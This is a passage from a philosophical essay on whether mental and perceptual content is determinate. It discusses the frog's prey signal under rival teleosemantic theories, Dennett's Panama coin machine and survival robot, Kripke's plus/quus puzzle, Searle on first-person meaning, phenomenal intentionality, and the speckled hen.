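Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". Cows can cause this only because the word is already connected with horses, whereas horses would make people say "horse" even if no cow ever did. So the word means "horse" and not "horse or cow". Allen applies this to the frog, whose tendency to snap at pellets depends on its tendency to snap at flies, and not the other way round, so the signal doesn't represent pellets.

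The frog's responses probably don't depend on each other in this way. If all flies turned white, the frog would probably stop snapping at them, because the convexity detectors that Lettvin and colleagues described hardly responded to light objects. But it would still snap at dark pellets. If we altered its detectors so that they ignored small dark moving things, it would stop snapping at both flies and pellets. Both responses therefore depend on a response to small dark moving things, which would make small dark moving things the content. Fodor could reply that frogs have these detectors only because the detectors helped their ancestors catch flies, but that reply appeals to evolution, which he wanted to avoid.

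### What natural selection can tell apart

Teleosemantics relies on evolution to explain what a state represents. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) sets out a simple version, in which a state has a certain content if it is supposed to occur only when that content is true. What the state is supposed to do depends on what helped earlier states of the same kind to survive and spread. Flies were present on many occasions when the prey signal helped an ancestral frog, so we can say that the signal is supposed to occur when there is a fly.

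Fodor objects that natural selection cannot tell apart properties that always occur together. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, a frog that represents flies and a frog that represents small dark moving things would snap on the same occasions and eat the same meals. Neither would leave more offspring, so selection couldn't have favoured one content over the other.

Fodor is right that the two frogs would do equally well, but two properties can occur together without playing the same part in explaining why a trait survived. Every heart that pumped blood also made a thumping noise, yet animals with hearts survived because their blood circulated. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection of a feature from selection for it. In his terms, there was selection of noisy hearts because there was selection for pumping. So the fact that two properties always occur together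 does not by itself show that selection leaves a trait's function open.

Pellets are easier to rule out. No ancestral frog lived longer because it swallowed one, so pellets don't help explain why frogs have the prey signal, and "fly or pellet" is not a good candidate for what the signal represents. Allen adds that the perfect pond is unrealistic, because frogs must have snapped at inedible things long before anyone made a pellet. In real frog history, therefore, "food" and "small dark moving thing" were never true on exactly the same occasions.

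Fodor's objection still applies when two properties both contributed to the signal's survival. The frog could detect flies because they were small, dark and moving, and it benefited from catching them because they were nutritious. As Karen Neander points out, the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. A full account of why the signal survived includes all three, so the history alone gives us no reason to choose one of them.

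Bergman describes a method, taken from Manolo Martínez, for comparing the candidate contents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a frog snaps at 100 small dark moving things, of which 80 are edible and 20 are drifting seeds. Each meal gains it 5 units of energy and each wasted snap uses 1. If the signal means "small dark moving thing", it is true all 100 times, and the average gain from a true signal is (80 × 5 − 20 × 1) / 100 = 3.8 units. If it means "food", it is true only 80 times, but the average gain from a true signal is 5 units. The first content therefore makes the signal true more often but less valuable when true, and the theory so far gives no way to decide which matters more.

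These numbers also fit Stich's point that a state can be useful even if it is usually false. If one object in six is edible, the frog's gain from one meal offsets its losses from five wasted snaps.

### What the tongue needs and what the eye detects

Ruth Millikan chooses between the candidates by asking what the user of the signal needs. In the frog's case, the user is the system that controls the tongue. This system can do its job only if something edible is nearby, and the kind of light that reached the eye makes no difference to it. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan rules out "black speck" and "shadow on the retina" because neither plays a direct part in how flicking the tongue leads to reproduction. The same reasoning places the content in the frog's surroundings rather than on its retina, since a retinal pattern can't feed the frog.

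This theory risks including too much in the content, because the user's success depends on many conditions. Neander gives the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female, who must be fertile and live long enough to lay her eggs if the chase is to produce offspring. If the content includes everything needed for success, the male misrepresents a healthy female whenever a bat is about to eat her. Millikan answers that the content must also be something the animal's detector can pick up. But Martínez argues that detectors can pick up even these specific conditions in the sense Millikan requires.

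David Papineau tries to avoid the difficulty by looking only at what the user of the signal, here the tongue, contributes. Other systems digest the fly, so he concludes that the tongue's job is just to catch flying insects. Bergman replies that no other system in the frog makes sure the insects aren't poisonous, so it is unclear why the tongue's job is to catch flying insects rather than flying insects that are safe to eat.

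As Bergman presents her, Neander starts from what the detector responds to and concludes that the frog represents a small dark moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't malfunctioned. Its eye, brain and tongue have all worked normally, so it seems odd to say that it has misperceived anything. Neander accepts that people often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but she thinks this is because we learn and draw inferences. A person can reason well from the evidence and still reach a false conclusion, whereas the frog's response to small dark things is presumably innate.

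One of Ewert's findings counts against this argument. When a black strip moves lengthwise against a white background, toads snap at its front end, where a worm's head would be. If the strip is white and the background black, they snap at its back end and usually miss. This is because their visual system picks out the place where the scene has just become darker, which is at the front of a black strip and at the back of a white one. The toad has surely got the position of its target wrong, even though nothing in it has broken and it hasn't drawn a bad inference. Neander could reply that the toad represents only where the scene became darker, and does so correctly. But then the content is no longer about the strip, only about something closer to the pattern of light on the retina.

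Neander's theory holds that the signal represents what the detector responds to. Its main difficulty is explaining why the signal would then represent the object rather than the pattern of light, which the detector responds to more directly. Neander has proposed an answer, but Bergman notes that several critics think it fails.

Another of Ewert's experiments may help her here. A fly 3 millimetres long makes an image the same size as that of a beetle twice as long and twice as far away. Ewert's group moved squares of various sizes, at various distances, around toads that were free to move. The fibres from the eye responded to the size of the image, but the cells in the tectum responded to the real size of the square. The state of these cells therefore goes with a single size of object but with many sizes of image. This is a good reason to say that the cells represent something about the object,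 though not a conclusive one, because we could still list every combination of image and distance cue that makes them fire. Also, in earlier tests on immobilised toads, the same cells responded to the size of the image.

The choice between Millikan and Neander depends partly on what we want content to explain. "Food" better explains why snapping has been good for frogs, while "small dark moving thing" better explains which things a frog can tell apart. Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu challenges Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary creatures that climb a hill at dusk because they like seeing red sunsets. They happen to be safe from their predators there, which is why this liking has survived. Millikan's theory seems to imply that their experience of the sunset means "no predators here", although a kimu might not recognise a predator if it met one.

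### One best property, or several contents

Artiga offers a way to choose between properties that all contributed to success. He accepts Millikan's method and uses it to list the properties that the user of the signal needed. He then asks which of them best explains why the others occur together. He compares this to cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that can cause both inflamed lungs and infertility. The disease explains why people with one of these conditions tend to have the other, but neither condition explains the disease.

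His own example is a group of cells in the dragonfly that respond to small moving targets and guide it to its prey. Dragonflies catch their prey about 95 per cent of the time. For simplicity, he supposes that they eat only mosquitoes. The properties on the list would include being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous. The fact that something is a mosquito explains why it is small and nutritious, but the fact that it is small doesn't explain why it is a mosquito. By this test, the cells should represent mosquitoes.

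The test is harder to apply to an animal with a mixed diet. Ewert mentions beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes as prey for toads. No single species explains why so many small moving things are nutritious. "Small animal" might, since animals move and are made of things a toad can digest. But protein could also explain the nutrition, and muscles the movement, and it isn't obvious which explanation is best. Artiga assumes that such questions have an objective answer, though he allows that two properties may explain the rest equally well, in which case both are part of the content. If different biologists prefer different explanations because they are asking different questions, his test won't give a single answer.

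Bergman thinks we should stop looking for a single correct content for the frog's visual state. Philosophers disagree about what that content would be and which theory gives it, and he thinks the best explanation is that nothing makes one of the candidates correct. He compares the frog's signal to a vague word such as "bald", which is still useful because it clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. There are also limits on what the frog's signal could represent, since nobody thinks it represents distant helicopters. Bergman imagines a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". A frog that understood the sentence could still use it to decide where to aim.

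His argument from disagreement is not very strong by itself, because philosophers disagree about many questions that have answers. But he gives a good explanation of why they disagree in this case. "Food" and "small dark moving thing" both describe real facts about what the signal is supposed to do, and the philosophers are arguing about which of these facts should be called "content". We could therefore say that the signal has several contents of slightly different kinds. If a pellet flies past, the signal is false as a signal of food and true as a signal of a small dark moving thing. Both statements can hold, so on this reading nothing about the frog is left unsettled.

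Artiga resists this conclusion because he thinks that if the frog's signal has no single content, many states in the human visual system may not have one either, although scientists seem to describe them as if they did. He also thinks it wildly implausible that the animal represents all the candidates together, as a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous mosquito. Bergman can agree with this last point, because a state can have several contents without having one that combines them all.

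### Dennett and Millikan on biological function

Dennett thinks that content depends on function, and sometimes there is no fact about function to discover. His example comes from Valentino Braitenberg, who asked why so many animals, from fish to people, have special wiring that responds to shapes with a vertical line of symmetry. Plants and landscapes seldom have this symmetry, and before people built churches and bridges, almost the only things that did were other animals facing the observer. Braitenberg concluded that the wiring detects, roughly, that someone is looking at you. When a fish's wiring responds, the fish typically turns towards the source and prepares to flee.

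We could call this wiring a detector of symmetry, of predators, or of predators, mates and rivals. "Symmetry" seems too cautious, because it leaves out why the wiring is useful. An engineer who had to build a fast predator detector for a fish might choose this design and accept some false alarms. But the animal that triggers the detector may also be a mate or a rival, and a fish has reason to notice these too. Dennett holds that we can support a description by finding out what the detector does for the fish, and that nothing further makes the description correct. When two descriptions have equally good support, he thinks there is no fact about which is right. He says the same about people and about a coin machine moved to Panama.

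The symmetry detector may not be a real case of a tie, however. "Another animal is facing you" covers predators, mates and rivals alike. If the fish does the same thing in all three cases and then takes a closer look, that may be all the detector represents. Its content would then be unspecific but definite. A tie is more likely if the signal goes to two places in the brain, one of which starts an escape and the other a courtship display. The first can do its job only if the animal facing the fish is a predator, and the second only if it is a mate.

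Millikan accepts that cases of this second kind exist. She imagines a perceptual organ that has to serve two purposes, each requiring slightly different information, so that selection pulls it in two directions at once. She would call its signals equivocal. Selection pressures can also alternate, for example as ice ages come and go, and leave an animal with a compromise that suits neither climate perfectly. She also thinks the content of the frog's signal is vague, because the cause of its success could equally be the presence of a fly, of nutrition for a frog, or of certain protein molecules.

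Millikan denies that this kind of indeterminacy spreads. Quine's rival translations of "gavagai" each required changes to the translation of other words. But natural selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so a doubt about one function doesn't force us to reinterpret the rest. We may be unable to say whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "food", but that is no reason to doubt that the frog's dimming detectors respond to a fall in light. She also warns against mistaking poor evidence about past selection for indeterminacy.

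Dennett and Millikan disagree partly about which stance comes first. As Millikan describes him, Dennett thinks we work out what evolution designed something for by taking the intentional stance towards evolution, treating it as if it had reasons. This leaves some freedom in the interpretation, as there is when we interpret a person. Millikan thinks the history of selection is a matter of fact, and that we are guessing at its effects when we attribute beliefs and desires to an animal. She concludes that most of our own thoughts also have definite contents, within fairly narrow limits.

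For the frog, their answers are quite close. Both allow that there may be no fact about whether the signal means "fly" or "food". Millikan leaves only a small range open, but the choice within it can still affect whether the frog is right, since an edible beetle is food but not a fly. The range is also small only if we accept that content depends on what the user of the signal needs. Neander's theory would make "small dark moving thing" a candidate again. If the facts about frogs don't settle whether Millikan or Neander has the better theory of content, the indeterminacy is wider than Millikan thinks, though still far narrower than Quine's. On both theories, the signal is clearly about something in front of the frog.

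### Whether biologists need one answer

Allen points out that biologists don't disagree about how to translate the frog's signals into English. He thinks we should judge a theory of content by how well it serves the sciences that attribute contents, and he finds better examples in research on animal calls. Chickens and vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a bird of prey, but mainly when others of their kind are near enough to benefit. The call would be useless without a companion, yet researchers say it means "bird of prey" and not "bird of prey and companion". They seem able to leave some of the conditions for the call's success out of its content without first having a general theory of content.

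The research on toads has also made progress without a precise answer. Ewert prefers to call the T5.2 cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, because they also respond to other shapes. By "prey" he means the range of shapes that toads hunt in his experiments, including strips of card. This definition let him compare the cells' responses with the toad's behaviour and predict what would happen when he damaged the pretectum. He did not need to decide whether a toad that hunts a strip of card has made a mistake.

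The best way to describe the signal's content depends on the question. To predict what a toad will do in a room full of moving pellets, a biologist needs to know which shapes and movements it responds to. To explain why toads have such detectors at all, or why the toad in that room is losing weight, she needs to mention food. This is close to Frances Egan's view that scientists assign contents to suit what they are trying to explain. A dispute about the signal's one true content would matter to these biologists only if the two sides expected different results, and so far they have not. Both sides can agree that the toad's detectors are working normally and that it has had nothing to eat.

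## Whether a further fact fixes what a person means

We may accept having no exact answer to what a frog represents, but this is harder to accept about ourselves, because each of us seems to know what we mean. Philosophers who think that people differ from machines in this respect often distinguish two kinds of intentionality. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality, which means it is about things only because of what people made it for and how they use it. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right, and many philosophers think that our thoughts have it. Dennett disagrees, arguing that our thoughts get their contents in much the same way as a coin machine's states do, and that the facts about what we mean are no deeper than the facts about what the machine's states mean.

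### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett again uses the example of a vending machine for US quarters, whose accepting state means "quarter" only because people wanted it to detect quarters. If somebody moves the machine to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas, as its new owner wants. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. The quarter, rather than the balboa, now counts as a slug. The accepting state now means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed.

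Dennett's argument from this machine to people has five steps:

1. What the machine's state means depends on the job someone chose the machine for, so the meaning can change while the inside stays the same.
2. The same is true of every artifact, however complicated.
3. Natural selection gave our own states their jobs, so their contents depend on those jobs in the same way.
4. Sometimes two accounts of a job have equally good support, and then no further fact makes one of them right.
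5. So when two such accounts give a person's state different contents, no further fact settles what she means.

Nearly everyone accepts the first step, but it doesn't lead to indeterminacy by itself. Dennett asks what the state means when the machine accepts its first balboa. If the Panamanian owner chose the machine for balboas, he says, it has correctly detected one, even if its counter still shows the million or more quarters it accepted in America. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing until someone sees a use for it. Both answers are definite. To get a tie between the two meanings, we need a stranger case, such as two partners who buy the machine together, one wanting it for quarters and the other for balboas, without ever discussing it.

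Some of Dennett's opponents agree that even a person's thoughts depend partly on her surroundings. Tyler Burge argues for this, but he assumes that there is always a fact about what she thinks. The two claims are compatible, since whether a woman is an aunt also depends on facts outside her body, and there is usually no doubt about it.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

The second step is that complexity makes no difference. To test this, Dennett imagines that you want to be alive in the year 2401, and that the only way is to spend the centuries asleep in a refrigerated capsule. You could leave the capsule in a sheltered place with a good energy supply, but someone might decide to build a road there. It would be safer to put the capsule inside a robot that can move. The robot would have to find energy, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with other sleepers' robots. Since you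 couldn't supervise it, it would need to make its own plans, and probably to monitor and report on its own states. Another robot might even persuade it to serve a different cause and take up a project that harms you.

Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived intentionality has to say that this robot merely behaves as if it were planning. Dennett replies that we have a similar origin. On Richard Dawkins's view of evolution, animals are survival machines for their genes, which, like the robot's sleeping owner, can't look after themselves. If the robot's origin prevents it from having original intentionality, ours should too.

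One reply is that the robot could come to have original intentionality. Dretske told Dennett that an artifact might acquire it by learning, though it could not have it when first made. Accepting this means rejecting the second step, but it also means giving up the idea that people are special because nobody built them for a purpose.

The third step, the comparison between selection and design, is easier to object to. A map gets its aboutness from a mapmaker who already had thoughts about the land. Natural selection has no thoughts, so our thoughts can't have borrowed their aboutness from it in that way. Dennett agrees that selection represents nothing, but says that if anything deserves to be called the original source of intentionality, it is selection, and that ours derives from it. This is partly a dispute about the word "derived". The more important difference is that an engineer can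 tell us what she wanted a robot's sensor to detect, whereas evolved organisms have no designer we could ask.

The comparison also has a gap, because nobody's ancestors survived by having thoughts about quarters. Selection gave us the ability to learn about new things, and the function of any particular thought must come largely from that learning. Dennett can accept this, because learning, like selection, keeps what works without fixing which description of its function is right. But evidence about evolution will rarely help much in working out what a person means by a particular word.

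Dennett supports the fourth step by arguing that designers don't have the final say on a thing's function either. Someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. We can insist that it is really a watch, but its maker's plan doesn't tell us what it will be good for. For the same reason, Dennett says that the Panamanian owner's choice also has to be interpreted, since the owner may be a fool. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the same choice decides what the first balboa means. If it does, then some facts about history fix content, as Millikan thinks. If it doesn't, Dennett needs another reason for his confident answer about the first coin. He may mean only that such facts give us good grounds for attributing content but don't always settle it. That would make the fourth step plausible, but it wouldn't tell us how often the facts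 about people fail to settle what they mean.

### Schmorses and marsh gas

In the first of Dennett's two examples, we take a man called Jones to a planet exactly like Earth except that it has schmorses where we have horses. Only a biologist with special equipment could tell the two animals apart, and the local people call schmorses "horses". Jones looks out of a window at a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality hold that he has either a false belief that he sees a horse or a true belief that he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. At most they would allow that the journey has confused him so badly that he has neither belief.

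It seems clear enough that Jones is wrong on his first day, because he learned the word "horse" from horses, remembers horses, and takes this animal to be another of the same kind. But if he stays for forty years and breeds schmorses, most of what he believes about "horses" will come from schmorses, and it would be odd to say that he is still making the same mistake. There need not have been a particular day on which the content of his belief changed.

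In the other example, a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane. We show them acetylene, which is also a hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. They know no chemistry, so nothing they have said or done shows whether "glug" means methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon. Lewis's appeal to natural properties doesn't obviously help, because both are presumably natural kinds. Dennett concludes that there is nothing to discover about whether calling acetylene glug was a mistake. If we teach them chemistry, they will have to choose one meaning, but that doesn't show that they meant it all along.

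In the self-published essay *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, Choi (2025) objects that cases like these may show only that a content is vague. Jones's belief "this is a chair" has borderline cases too, such as a half-broken chair, but it may still have one definite content. Choi grants that it is unclear how far this applies to horses and schmorses, because some philosophers think natural kinds have sharp boundaries.

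The vagueness reply works quite well for Jones's forty years, where the change is gradual. It is less natural for "glug", because acetylene is not a borderline case of methane. We could say that "glug" has a third meaning, something like "methane or anything sufficiently similar", and that acetylene is a borderline case of that. The tribe's thoughts would then have a single content, but there would still be no fact about whether the tribe was wrong to call acetylene "glug", and Dennett's opponents said there must be such a fact.

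### Plus and quus

Arithmetic removes the problem of vague boundaries. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his example. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57, and we ask him for 68 + 57. He says 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past he used "plus" for a different function, quus:

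x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Everything Jones has said, including his answers of "4" to 2 + 2 and "110" to 55 + 55, fits both plus and quus. If he has meant quus all along and wants to keep using the word in the same way, he should now answer "5".

The sceptic lets Jones remember everything he has ever done or thought, and asks which of these facts made his word mean plus. He had never considered 68 + 57, so he can't say that he once told himself the answer. If he says that he learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps of stones together, she can ask what he meant by "count". Perhaps he meant counting in the ordinary way unless one of the heaps had 57 stones or more, and in that case saying "5". Any rule he states in words raises the same question about those words. She asks about his past meaning only so that they can rely on their present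 words to discuss it. If no fact fixed what he meant then, the same is true of what he means now.

The most popular answer is that Jones means plus because he is disposed to give the sum. He would have said "125" yesterday if someone had asked him. Kripke raises three objections:

- Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he had finished reading them, so he isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers.
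- People can be disposed to make mistakes. Smith never carries, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions fix meaning, he means some other function by "plus" and has got its value right.
- A disposition concerns what Jones will say, whereas what he means bears on what he should say.

The third objection has led to a long debate about whether meaning involves a kind of obligation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only that Jones should say "125" if he wants to keep using "plus" as he did before. Someone who could explain Jones's earlier meaning in terms of dispositions could probably accept that. So the objections from finite dispositions and from mistakes are more serious.

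### Can dispositions reach further than behaviour?

Simon Blackburn replies that even a glass has dispositions it will never show. It would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, we can ask what Jones would say if he repeated the steps he already uses as many times as a long sum requires. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, whereas Jones would need an enormous brain to deal with the longest numbers. With a large enough brain he could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks he has that ability now.

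Boghossian is right that Jones has no disposition to finish such sums, but Blackburn's reference to steps has more merit than this suggests. Suppose Jones adds in columns. He needs to know the hundred sums of two single digits and have the habit of carrying. The same habits produce his answers to short and long sums. To compute the original quus, he would also need a habit of checking whether either number had reached 57, which he lacks. This difference in how Jones works would exist even if we never asked him about a number above 57.

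The problem about numbers that are too long for Jones remains. A pocket calculator with room for eight digits can't show the answer to 99,999,999 + 1. Because its makers wanted it to add, we say that it adds and has run out of space, not that it correctly computes a function with no value for those numbers. Kripke makes the general point that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. Jones therefore raises the same problem as the coin machine. If nobody designed him to add, we need to know why his failure with long numbers counts as running out of space.

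Jared Warren tries to explain what fixes a person's meaning in terms of dispositions alone. On his account, Jones means addition if he reliably gives the sum when he is sober, rested and otherwise clear-headed, and the share of his answers that are wrong approaches zero as he answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could have this disposition and still mean something like quus, so that many of his answers would be wrong. That objection is a little unfair to Warren, because he is proposing that meaning addition consists in having this disposition. Smith is a better counterexample, because he forgets to carry even when he is clear-headed, and we still want to say that he means addition and is bad at it. We might add that Smith would accept correction, but someone who meant a different function might also defer to a teacher.

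Lewis thinks that Jones's dispositions don't have to settle what he means on their own. Adding is the same thing throughout, while quadding, his word for computing quus, is "worse by a disjunction", because it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Unless something in Jones makes him treat large numbers differently, we should take him to mean addition, the more natural function. Boghossian doubts that any single idea of naturalness could cover both green things and mathematical functions. Others object that Jones knows what he means without drawing any conclusions about naturalness. That is true, but it need not trouble Lewis, since people also know when they are in pain without knowing what pain consists in.

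Dennett could say something similar. Until somebody asks Jones about large numbers, "Jones means plus" and "Jones means quus" predict his answers equally well, but the quus rule takes longer to state. On Dennett's account of patterns, the extra length is a reason to prefer the plus interpretation. Quus is therefore a poor example of a tie between interpretations, even though no behaviour of Jones's could rule out every version of it.

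Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about Jones makes him mean plus, but says that we can still properly attribute that meaning to him if his answers agree with ours often enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, this account appeals to a community whose members respond alike. Such attributions are useful because, for example, we would rather buy five apples from a grocer who counts the way we do. Boghossian objects that an attribution can be proper only if there is a rule for making it, and the sceptic has argued that there are no facts about which rule anybody follows. This is a serious problem for someone who denies all facts about meaning, but Dennett rejects only further facts beyond the best interpretation, so he can say that "Jones means plus" is true.

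### A quus for logic

Choi thinks that Dennett's view fails when we apply Kripke's problem to logic. Choi's example is a word that works like "if" in shorter sentences but makes any sentence of 50 or more words or symbols false. Alice has dealt with only one sentence that long. She judged it false, though it was true on the ordinary meaning of "if". Either she meant "if" and made a mistake, or she meant the odd word and was right. Dennett might say that natural selection favoured reasoning that leads to true conclusions, because true beliefs are useful, so Alice must have meant "if". Choi replies that this is circular, because the truth of Alice's sentences depends on what she means by "if" and so can't help explain that meaning.

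The circle seems avoidable. A biologist can describe in her own words which habits of inference led Alice's ancestors to water and which led them over a cliff, without first translating anything the ancestors said. The theory has more trouble with long conditionals. Hardly anyone's survival can have depended on them, so selection alone can't have favoured "if" over the odd word.

Choi goes further and concludes that at least our logical thoughts must have original intentionality. Choi argues that we can't say two interpretations of Alice disagree unless the interpreters share a logic. This shows that people have to take some of their own words for granted when they interpret others, as Jones and the sceptic had to when they discussed Jones's past, but it doesn't follow that a further fact fixes what those words mean.

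### Searle's knowledge of rabbits

John Searle thinks we already know that some further fact fixes meaning, because we know what we mean. Searle (2010), in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, a reprint of a 1987 paper, begins from Quine's behaviourist assumptions, on which only dispositions to speech fix meaning. He accepts that these dispositions leave it open whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". If nothing else fixed meaning, there would be no difference in Searle's own case between meaning one and meaning the other, but he knows that there is. He concludes that Quine's argument refutes the assumptions it starts from.

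This is a legitimate way to argue, because we would be right to reject a theory of meaning if it implied that nobody has ever meant anything. Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, defends Quine by pointing out that he wanted to undermine the ordinary idea of meaning, not describe it. Quine also thought that the problem arises in our own language. We could translate an English sentence into the islander's language with one manual and back into English with another, and end up with a different sentence. Hossein Khani adds that Quine can't simply give up behaviourism in linguistics, because it follows from his view that physical facts are all the facts there are. That explains why Quine would not be persuaded by Searle, but it gives the rest of us no reason to accept Quine's assumptions. Somebody could hold that all facts are physical and still think that facts about the brain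 matter to meaning.

It is less clear that Searle has the knowledge his argument needs. An English speaker will say that a rabbit's ear is an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit. So the two expressions differ for her, and Quine can find the difference in what she says. They still differ if we reinterpret all her words together by replacing every object with another, as Putnam suggested. "Rabbit" will then be true of one collection of things and "undetached rabbit part" of another. To rule out this reinterpretation, she would have to know that "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not to their replacements. She can say, "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits," but her sentence is true on both interpretations, because the reinterpretation applies to the whole sentence.

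This suggests a modest explanation of first-person authority, the special standing we give to what people say about their own thoughts and meanings. An interpreter may be wrong about what a speaker means by "rabbit", but the speaker can hardly be wrong when she says she means rabbits, because she uses the same word to say so. Hossein Khani also argues that Quine could accept first-person authority on an account that takes no position on what meaning ultimately is. If so, first-person authority is real but isn't evidence of a further fact.

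Searle could reply that he knows more than a true sentence, because he is aware of thinking about a rabbit. To support this, he needs to explain how awareness could give a thought its content.

### Content from experience

Phenomenal intentionality is supposed to provide a further fact that fixes what a person means. Its defenders hold that the most basic kind of content comes from what it is like to be in a mental state. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, gives the example of an experience of a blue triangle. It seems inconceivable that someone could have this experience without something seeming blue to her. Even a brain in a vat, without a normal connection to the world, would apparently have experiences in which things seem a certain way. Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and Adam Pautz have defended views of this kind. Mendelovici considers it an advantage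 of the approach that it gives definite contents in cases where rival theories leave them indeterminate.

When a rabbit runs across a lawn, we usually see one whole animal moving against the grass, and the animal seems to last from one moment to the next. If the way things seem gives experiences their content, this experience is more plausibly about a rabbit than about a rabbit part or a rabbit stage. Evans had to appeal to how the speaker uses adjectives to get the same result.

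But experience doesn't settle Dennett's own examples. A horse and a schmorse look the same to Jones, so his experience can't determine which of them he is thinking about. The marsh people can't see methane, and their experience of it need not distinguish "methane" from "gaseous hydrocarbon". Mendelovici accepts that contents which depend on a person's surroundings go beyond that person's experience, so she has to explain them in some other way.

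It is also hard to find anything in Jones's experience that makes him mean plus rather than quus. When he adds 68 and 57, he may hear the word "plus" in his head, picture two columns of figures and feel that he knows how to go on. Someone who meant quus could have the same experiences until he came to answer. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning plus has its own feel, which we know by introspection, and argued that this doesn't rule out quus either. A feeling that accompanies the word doesn't determine how Jones should answer for numbers he has never added before.

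A defender can say that this treats the experience as a mere sensation, like a headache, when it is an experience of understanding addition. Jones would then not need to interpret it, just as he doesn't need to interpret a blue experience to find out that something looks blue. Kripke thought that appealing to a basic state of meaning plus was desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a finite state could cover infinitely many sums. Boghossian answers that Kripke never showed that anything is wrong with such states. That seems a fair reply, but we would still like an independent reason to believe that Jones's experience covers every sum. We have one for blue, since we can't imagine the experience without the content, but we can easily imagine someone who has Jones's words, pictures and confidence and goes on to say "5".

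Mendelovici's own account of thought makes this reason even harder to find. She considers someone who thinks that the mental supervenes on the physical (roughly, that there can be no mental difference without a physical one). Only the word "supervenes", an image of one thing above another and a vague sense of dependence may pass through this person's mind, but the full content of the thought is much richer.

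### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

Most of our beliefs are not conscious at any given time. The woman at the office believed that her keycard was at home while she read her email, and there was nothing it was like to believe it. If all content comes from experience, something has to connect this belief with experiences she was not having.

Kriegel and Pautz both rely on interpretation. As Mendelovici summarises them, Kriegel gives an unconscious state roughly the content that an ideal observer would attribute to it from Dennett's intentional stance, and Pautz uses something close to Lewis's method. Their interpreters start with more evidence than Quine's linguist, because the contents of conscious experience are already fixed. This would exclude many strange interpretations, but it wouldn't decide between two that fit the person's experiences and everything else about her equally well.

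Mendelovici instead thinks that we give our own mental states further contents, much as we can make a salt shaker stand for a getaway car by deciding that it does. The person thinking about supervenience has only a vague content in mind, but she is disposed to take it to stand for a fuller one, and this makes it stand for the fuller one. On this view, beliefs are fictions that become true because we make them up. Introspection can't tell us whether our beliefs are there when we aren't looking, which Mendelovici compares to a refrigerator light that is on whenever we open the door. She thinks they are there, but only because we put them there.

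This account fits the keycard well. If the woman would say "in the house" whenever and however somebody asked her where the card was, she would be disposed to give her belief that content, so the belief would have had it before anyone asked. If her answer would depend on whether the question mentioned the car, the belief may have no such content until she decides. Dennett could agree with nearly all of this. Because Mendelovici's account relies on dispositions, it also faces Kripke's problem. Jones's disposition to spell out "plus" as "count them all together" helps only if something fixes what he takes "count" to mean.

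### Whether introspection can break the tie

Introspection does not by itself decide between interpretations that behaviour leaves open, because the judgement "I am thinking of a rabbit" is itself a thought, and we can reinterpret it along with the thought it is about. If nothing fixes the content of thoughts in general, nothing fixes the content of introspective judgements either.

A defender of phenomenal intentionality can answer that experience, not introspection, fixes the content. Introspection is only how we find out what the content is, and it is sometimes inaccurate. Mendelovici explicitly allows that it can miss a lot. Someone may be aware of believing that a certain philosophical argument is terrible without having its premises in mind, or even being able to distinguish it from similar arguments.

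This answer avoids the circle, but it weakens Searle's case, which relied on our knowing from the inside exactly what we mean. If introspection can miss much of a thought's content, our confidence that we mean plus or methane is not good evidence that experience alone fixes what we mean. The case is better for blue and for a rabbit in plain view, where we are trying to describe how things seem, though even there experience can make content only as exact as the experience itself.

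## How precise the content of perception is

Many visual experiences are imprecise. Gilbert Ryle suggested the best-known example to A. J. Ayer. Suppose we glance in good light at a hen with 47 speckles on the side facing us. The hen looks speckled, but it doesn't look as if it has 47 speckles rather than 46 or 50. Ayer thought that when we see the hen, we are directly aware of an inner appearance of it, and Ryle asked how many speckles that appearance has.

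Ryle's question is awkward mainly if an experience is like a picture, since a painter who paints each speckle has to paint some particular number of them. Hume seems to hold such a view in a passage quoted by Stazicker (2011) in *Attention and the Indeterminacy of Visual Experience*, where he says that no object can appear to the senses without a definite degree of quantity and quality. Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, uses the term "pictorialist" for the underlying assumption that we see general features, such as being speckled, only by way of more specific ones. Munton rejects this assumption because vision often starts from uncertainty and can pick up a general feature without the details.

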